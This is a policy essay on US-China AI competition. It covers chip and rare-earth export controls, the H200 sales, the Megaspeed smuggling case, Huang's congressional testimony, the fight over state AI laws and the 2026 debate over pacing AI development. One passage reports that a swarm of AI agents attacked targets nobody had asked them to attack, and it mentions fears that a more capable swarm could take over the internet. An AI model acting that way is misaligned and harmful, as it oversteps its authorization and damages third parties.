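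On 9 October Beijing went much further, announcing that foreign companies would need a Chinese licence even for trade between two other countries if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of a product's value. It would decide applications case by case if the materials were for advanced chips or for AI with military uses. The approach resembles the American foreign direct product rules, which BIS uses to control chips made in Taiwan.

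A week later Overly spoke to Liza Tobin, who used to run China policy at the National Security Council and now advises on geopolitical risk. Politico titled the episode "Why the latest U.S.-China tech fight may be the biggest yet", and Tobin was to explain why the coming weeks would be pivotal.

Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea on 30 October. China suspended its October rules for a year, and in return the United States suspended a September BIS rule for the same length of time. That rule had extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by those on it, to stop listed companies from buying through subsidiaries. The United States had therefore set aside a security measure to keep its supply of metals.

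Both countries weaken their leverage by using it. When China withholds magnets, foreign buyers pay for mines and refineries elsewhere, much as Chinese companies buy Huawei's chips when they cannot get Nvidia's. But China's restrictions do harm faster, which favours Beijing in a negotiation that lasts a few months. A car factory without magnets stops in weeks, while a company that cannot buy new chips can keep using its old ones.

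### The H200 and the case for selling

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which does arithmetic 6.7 times as fast as the H20 and scores more than three times the licensing threshold. ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) reports that the administration approved the exports a month later, on conditions that included an adequate supply in the United States. The government's share rose to 25 per cent. Officials collected it as an import tariff by routing the chips from Taiwan through the United States, avoiding the ban on taxing exports.

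Trump and Xi held further talks in May 2026, and the permission remained in place afterward. Nvidia still had the government's approval to ship the H200 to China when it announced in November that it was "no longer shipping" the chip there.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued for years that bans push China to build up its own chip industry, while sales keep its companies dependent on American technology. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, adds that America should get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. Sellers also say that the revenue pays for American research. This is the weaker part of their case, at least for Nvidia, which could have lost every Chinese customer in the financial year to January 2025 and still afforded its research several times over. That year it earned $17 billion of its revenue in China and spent $12.9 billion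 on research and development, and its operating profit after that spending was $81 billion.

Opponents reply that Chinese AI companies find compute harder to get than any other input, so every chip sold eases a rival's main constraint. Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI developer Anthropic, thinks the United States should sell China neither powerful chips nor the equipment to make them, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Both executives have a commercial interest in their position, because Huang wants to sell to Chinese AI companies and Anthropic competes with some of them.

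Much of the dispute is about whether Nvidia chips sold in China replace Huawei chips or add to the total supply. If Huawei has chips it cannot sell, each H200 takes a sale from Huawei, and Huang has a point. If Huawei already sells everything its suppliers can make, each H200 adds to China's compute. McGuire's figures for 2025, in which Huawei makes a few hundred thousand AI chips at most, fit the second case better.

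Huawei's orders and prices before and after a period of H200 sales would be a good test of Huang's argument. If they fell, and Chinese companies invested less in chip factories, his argument would gain a lot of support. If Huawei kept growing while its customers trained larger models on Nvidia's chips, his opponents would be right. A slower test is whether Chinese developers keep writing software for Nvidia's chips even when a decent Chinese chip is available, as they would if they were really dependent. The H20 affair already counts against Huang on this point, since Beijing discouraged purchases as soon as Washington allowed them. Beijing seems to want self-sufficiency whether or not American companies may sell.

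### Megaspeed and rented chips

Chinese companies also get Nvidia's chips without a licence for China, either by buying smuggled ones or by renting chips in data centres abroad. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggling and remote access probably account for almost half of China's AI compute. If that is roughly right, the argument over H200 licences concerned only part of the supply.

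The best-known case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that spent at least $4.6 billion on Nvidia servers and planned to rent them to Chinese customers, including Alibaba, according to Grunewald. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation into whether Megaspeed broke the export controls, and that US authorities say Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. Stanciuc's *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the company went on to import another $787 million of Nvidia chips. Nvidia sells many of its chips to computer makers, which sell the finished machines, so Megaspeed could have imported the chips without buying them from Nvidia. No byline or episode connects Overly with the 2026 reporting on Megaspeed.

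In late November 2026, chips from Nvidia's advanced Blackwell series were found at a data centre in Shanghai. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’* (2026) reports that the site had links to Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of spying for China. The discovery is strong evidence that restricted chips reached China, but it does not establish who sent them or what Nvidia knew. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Jensen Huang or Nvidia. Jensen Huang had resigned earlier in November over his relationship with Alice Huang, and returned 11 days later at Trump's urging.

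While he was out of office, BIS moved against the rental of chips. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November, a seller anywhere in the world needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as a total score of 12 million. For chips like the H200 that is

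12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 chips

This limit is low, since DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which have the same score per chip, and a cluster of that size would be 2.7 times the limit. Operators cannot avoid the limit by spreading chips over several sites that work as one. Operators already above it have 90 days to get a licence.

BIS also began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. For these five countries, it has in effect returned to the thinking behind the tiered rule. The new controls still depend on what a seller knows about the final user, and a Chinese company that rents through intermediaries can be hard to identify.

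BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The Treasury had led the 2025 trade talks with China, so it may be readier than BIS to trade a control away, though this rule made the controls stricter.

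### Huang before Congress

House members questioned Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours on 1 December 2026, and the Senate Banking Committee heard him in public two days later. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he told the senators. Grunewald points out that he had insisted for years there was no evidence of smuggling. He now maintained that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them to China, but his statement does not show how hard the company looked. The chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee saw "willful blindness" in Huang's closed-door testimony, according to CBS News' *Jensen Huang's testimony showed "willful blindness" over national security risks* (2026).

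Huang said the problem lay further down the supply chain, with cloud companies that are not Nvidia's own customers. He told the senators about new software that helps verify a chip's location, but conceded that some customers and countries might not accept it. He also defended selling older chips to China where the government permits it, which Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, called "totally unacceptable".

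Members of both parties were critical, and some of their criticism was directed at the administration. Elizabeth Warren, the Senate Banking Committee's senior Democrat, asked why the government had let Huang put profits ahead of national security (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

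Members of Congress who want stricter controls had planned to attach them to the annual defence bill and had counted on OpenAI's support. On 20 October POLITICO reported that the company had stopped pressing for such limits (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia*). In March 2025 OpenAI had backed "strict export controls" on China. Its proposed policy framework of June 2026 had one line on strengthening export controls and did not name China. A lobbyist told POLITICO that there was "no appetite to challenge the president at this moment". OpenAI also has business reasons to stay quiet, since Nvidia completed a $30 billion investment in it in February and later agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion for a data centre in Ohio. The story relies on unnamed aides and lobbyists and does not establish which motive mattered more. Anthropic, by contrast, left a technology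 trade group in September over the group's efforts to soften the chip bills. All of this happened before the Megaspeed affair forced Huang's resignation, and officials across the political spectrum have since cited the scandal in calling for tighter controls.

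## Competition with China as an argument against AI regulation

Before members of Congress cited the rivalry with China to demand stricter rules for Nvidia, AI developers and their investors had long used it to resist rules for themselves. They argued that American rules on AI would slow American developers and so help China take the lead. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, called Chinese dominance the single greatest risk of AI in an essay against safety regulation. The day after attending Trump's second inauguration, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America "Must Win the AI War".

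In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a 165-page essay urging the US government to build superintelligence before China did, through an effort like the Manhattan Project. Months later the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, of which Overly's guest Jacob Helberg was a member, made a similar recommendation to Congress. The Guardian reported this history in a September 2026 article, which 观察者网's *“不能让中国追上”，美国AI巨头越来越鹰* (2026) summarised for Chinese readers.

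### State laws and the Paris summit, February 2025

On 4 February 2025, eight days after the DeepSeek sell-off, Overly interviewed Andreessen Horowitz's head of AI policy. Politico opened the episode description with the "fresh concerns" that DeepSeek had raised about America's standing in the AI race, then turned to state legislatures, which were regulating faster than Congress. Andreessen Horowitz warned against differing state laws and wanted federal law to preempt, or override, those that regulate the development of AI. On its face, that would leave states free to regulate how AI is used, for example by punishing fraud committed with a chatbot.

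DeepSeek's success was poor evidence for the firm's case, because state rules had little chance to slow American developers before DeepSeek caught up. California's governor had vetoed the state's main AI safety bill in September 2024, and Colorado's broad AI law had not yet taken effect.

Overly spoke with Yoshua Bengio, a professor and pioneer of modern AI, on 7 February, shortly before world leaders met in Paris for the AI Action Summit. Earlier summits had focused on AI's risks, while the Paris meeting was about deploying it quickly. Bengio urged leaders not to give up on safety.

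Vice President JD Vance told the summit that the Trump administration would focus on building AI, not "handwringing" over safety, and warned Europe and China not to stand in the way of American dominance. The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's declaration, which China signed. Alondra Nelson, a professor who co-wrote the Biden administration's AI Bill of Rights, was in the audience. She spoke to Overly on 13 February in a Politico episode titled "A skeptical take on Vance's AI agenda".

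### The attempts to stop the states

In May 2025 House Republicans narrowly passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing new AI regulations for ten years. Overly discussed the proposal on 22 May with Sam Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation. The industry supported it, while state attorneys general and people worried about AI safety opposed it. Politico reported that even some opponents of technology regulation thought it too broad and too long. Companies can reasonably object to following fifty different laws, but Congress usually addresses that problem by replacing them with one federal law, and the House didn't propose one. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

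Trump published his AI Action Plan three weeks later. He wanted federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when deciding where to spend money, and to avoid funding states whose rules they found burdensome. On 24 July, Overly and Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the libertarian Abundance Institute, discussed how officials could carry out the plan. Politico called the plan largely a gift to Silicon Valley, but said it would also draw technology companies into Trump's "war on wokeness". Because the plan was a policy statement and not a law, the state rules stayed in force.

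In September, officials at POLITICO's technology summit discussed Washington's efforts to fend off "China — and California", according to the description of Overly's 18 September episode. Of the four episode descriptions that cover the fight over state laws between May and December, only this one mentions China. California adopted a new AI safety law later that month, and on 9 October Overly discussed the law and the risk of overregulation with Matt Mahan, the mayor of San Jose.

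Trump announced in December that he would sign an order against state AI laws. Overly and two Politico reporters discussed it in an episode on 11 December, the day Trump signed it. Politico expected the order to please technology executives, anger some Republicans and start a legal battle with the states. It later corrected the episode because it had mischaracterised Andreessen Horowitz's policy position. Politico did not specify the error in the published correction, but the firm's position is easy to overstate because in February it had asked Congress to override only some state rules.

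Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome laws and withhold some broadband money from the states that have them. A president cannot repeal a state law by order; that takes Congress or a court. The main AI bills before Congress a year later would leave stronger state laws in place.

### The case for putting the race first

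The competition argument combines four claims: that the rules significantly slow American developers, that Chinese developers carry no comparable burden, that losing the lead would do more harm than the rules prevent, and that the United States could not protect its lead by other means, such as chip controls or an agreement with Beijing.

Supporters have their best case when AI improves quickly. Suppose the power of the leading models doubles at regular intervals. The leader's advantage is then

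advantage = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

If the power of AI models doubles every six months, a leader with a six-month lead has models twice as powerful as its rival's. If it doubles every three months, the same lead makes them four times as powerful, and a rule that delays the leader by three months cuts that advantage in half. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks progress has sped up drastically since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps build its successors. If Amodei is right, a delay does more damage to a country's position than it used to, and a country that falls behind may find it very hard to catch up. American rules also bind companies in the United States but not their rivals in China. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Trump on these grounds.

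### What the rules cost

California's law of September 2025 is a useful test of this argument because the industry's allies in Washington were thinking of California. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. DeepSeek used about 3.3 × 10²⁴ to train V3, so a company could use thirty times as much computation and still be below the threshold. Most of the duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 per cent of such a developer's annual revenue.

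Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the American compute advantage at ten to one and the effect of concrete safety demands on the race at perhaps 1 to 2 per cent. If the rules used up 2 per cent of American compute, the advantage would shrink from 10 to 9.8. The blog is sympathetic to AI safety and the estimate is rough, but even if the rules used up 10 per cent, the advantage would still be nine to one.

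Other rules are more expensive. A 2021 study for the European Commission found that the EU's planned requirements could add about 17 per cent to the cost of a high-risk AI system if its maker had none of the required controls already. Colorado's law covers AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending, so it applies to many small companies that have no compliance department. The industry's complaint about a patchwork of state laws is strongest here, though a burden on companies that screen job applicants has little effect on who trains the best model. Rules can also help a company sell its products. Miriam Vogel, who runs the non-profit EqualAI, told Overly in October 2025 that the AI industry's profits depend partly on setting ground rules.

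The proposals of late 2026 would cost time as well as money. Amodei suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build the next one, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). If a company went through three such waits of 90 days each, it would lose up to

3 × 90 = 270 days

or about nine months. Brookings puts the best Chinese models several months or more behind the American ones, so in the worst case the waits could use up the whole lead. The real loss would be smaller, because engineers could keep working with the older model in the meantime. But the competition argument is a serious objection to a rule of this kind, as it never was to California's.

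### China's own rules

Chinese developers work under heavy regulation. Since August 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register their models before offering the public a chatbot or similar service that could sway opinion. American companies needed no such permission to release a chatbot in 2025. Under a Chinese technical standard from February 2024, a model should refuse at least 95 per cent of test questions on forbidden subjects and no more than 5 per cent of acceptable ones. China has also required companies to label AI-generated content since September 2025.

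DeepSeek and its Chinese competitors nearly caught up with the American companies under China's licensing system. They might have done better without it, but their progress makes it hard to argue that requiring companies to publish safety plans would lose the United States the race.

However, the Chinese rules mostly govern the content that models generate for the public. They exempt research and development that is not offered to the public, so a laboratory can train a very powerful model without seeking permission. The industry also puts little pressure on the government for stricter safety rules. Lin (2026), in *China hat keine Zeit für KI-Panik*, reports that Chinese developers dismiss the American alarm as hypocrisy and regard the loss of control over AI as a purely American worry. If Washington made its companies slow down, Chinese companies would probably not face a matching requirement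 unless Beijing agreed to one.

### What a lost lead would cost

Anthropic, which wants more regulation, has itself warned about the United States losing its lead over China. In its scenario for 2028, American policymakers fail to close the loopholes in the chip controls, and Chinese companies catch up or move ahead. Authoritarian governments set the rules for AI and use the best models for automated repression.

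In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". A country can lead in some capabilities and not in others, by a little or a lot, for a month or a decade. Military power also depends on factories, energy, engineers and alliances, and Bauschard finds no explanation of how a slightly better model would outweigh them all.

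The danger from AI itself is no better measured. In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that behaved as badly could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

A rule passes the test if

(fall in chance of disaster × damage) > (rise in chance of losing the lead × cost of losing it)

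Suppose a rule makes an AI disaster one percentage point less likely and losing the lead to China 0.1 points more likely. The rule is worth having unless losing the lead would be more than ten times as bad as the disaster. Nobody has reliable estimates of these numbers, but a rule that slows development only slightly is easier to justify than a long delay, and opponents who treat every rule as a threat to the lead ignore that difference.

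Some developers in China reason the same way. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote in a September 2026 post that other companies would build the same models if he slowed his own work, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He added that he particularly does not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI (translated in Zhang, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, 2026). If developers in both countries reason like this, each side will hurry because the other does. Analysts told CBS News that the race could drive all of humanity "off a cliff" (*U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*).

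### Protecting the lead by other means

If chip controls can keep China behind, American developers have room to take more care. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in AI compute at nine to one and argues that the country may lose little or no speed overall by slowing down. As AI takes over more of the research, extra chips do the work of extra researchers and run more experiments at once. In CSIS's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, a vice-president of Tencent's cloud business calls the chip shortage the most severe problem and expects tighter controls to widen the gap in the short term.

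Parrack considers the possibility that China could pool its compute while the United States could not, which is a serious problem for the argument. If four American companies split the nine-to-one advantage equally, each would have only 2.25 times China's total, and a single national project in China could come close to any one of them. The advantage would also shrink if the export controls failed, as the Megaspeed case suggests they can. An administration that opposes regulation because of China weakens its own case by approving sales of the H200.

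An agreement with Beijing to slow both sides would remove the problem more directly. At their summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would qualify. Within a week, Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

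*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. It says Washington should therefore be ready to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal, and to give it up in exchange for slower development in China. If Salib is right about Beijing, the two alternatives conflict, because chip controls give the United States something to offer, but insisting on keeping them for good means asking China to agree to stay behind. Dean Ball, whom OpenAI hired after he left the White House, is also pessimistic about cooperation, according to 观察者网.

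### The pacing debate, September to December 2026

The industry had split by 2026. In June, executives who had supported Trump's deregulation complained that his improvised crackdown on AI was worse than anything Biden had proposed, according to a POLITICO story cited in Constantin's *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (2026). In an essay on 12 September, Amodei called for slowing AI development in three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators employee-level access, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the essay, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026).

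Amodei shares the concern about China behind the competition argument. In passages quoted by Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), he wrote that a Chinese lead would pose a "grave danger" and proposed measures against Chinese AI companies that he expected to widen the American lead over the next three to five years. In his view, these controls give safety work the time it needs. The state-backed Global Times objected to the controls and called the essay a "Cold War playbook", while Leavy objected to the slowdown Amodei also wants and called the same plan a gift to China.

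When asked the next day whether the industry should slow down or face tighter rules, Trump replied that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). Congress was in no hurry to regulate either (PBS News, 2026, *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*). David Sacks, a White House adviser, suggested that someone had "orchestrated" the resignation of the Anthropic researcher who had started the debate (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). At the end of the month, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

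Some people also used China to discredit people who wanted to slow AI development. When Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on the dangers of AI with two Chinese scholars, allies of the industry attacked him for it. Others blamed Chinese propaganda for local opposition to data centres. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) calls that theory far-fetched. *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism* (Hyams, 2026) argues that the two countries should treat safety as a shared priority. Hyams sits on the board of a political fund that campaigns for AI guardrails.

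In November, Amodei set out principles for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), including risk assessments, outside testing and speed limits on AI that improves itself. He still opposed a general pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic. But on the same day as Amodei, leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for strict limits, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

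Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. The charge has some merit, because a company with billions in revenue can pay for audits and resident evaluators more easily than a new competitor can. Lawmakers could address much of this concern by exempting small developers, as California did. The objection is also separate from the one about China, since rules that protect Anthropic from American start-ups could hurt competition at home without affecting the race with China. A rule that suits Anthropic may also still reduce a real danger.

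Three bills to regulate the most advanced AI were before Congress in early December 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* in the newsletter Transformer. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is milder, with no binding federal safety standards. All three would place a new regulator in the Commerce Department. The department would then be responsible for both keeping advanced chips from China and deciding when American developers must wait.
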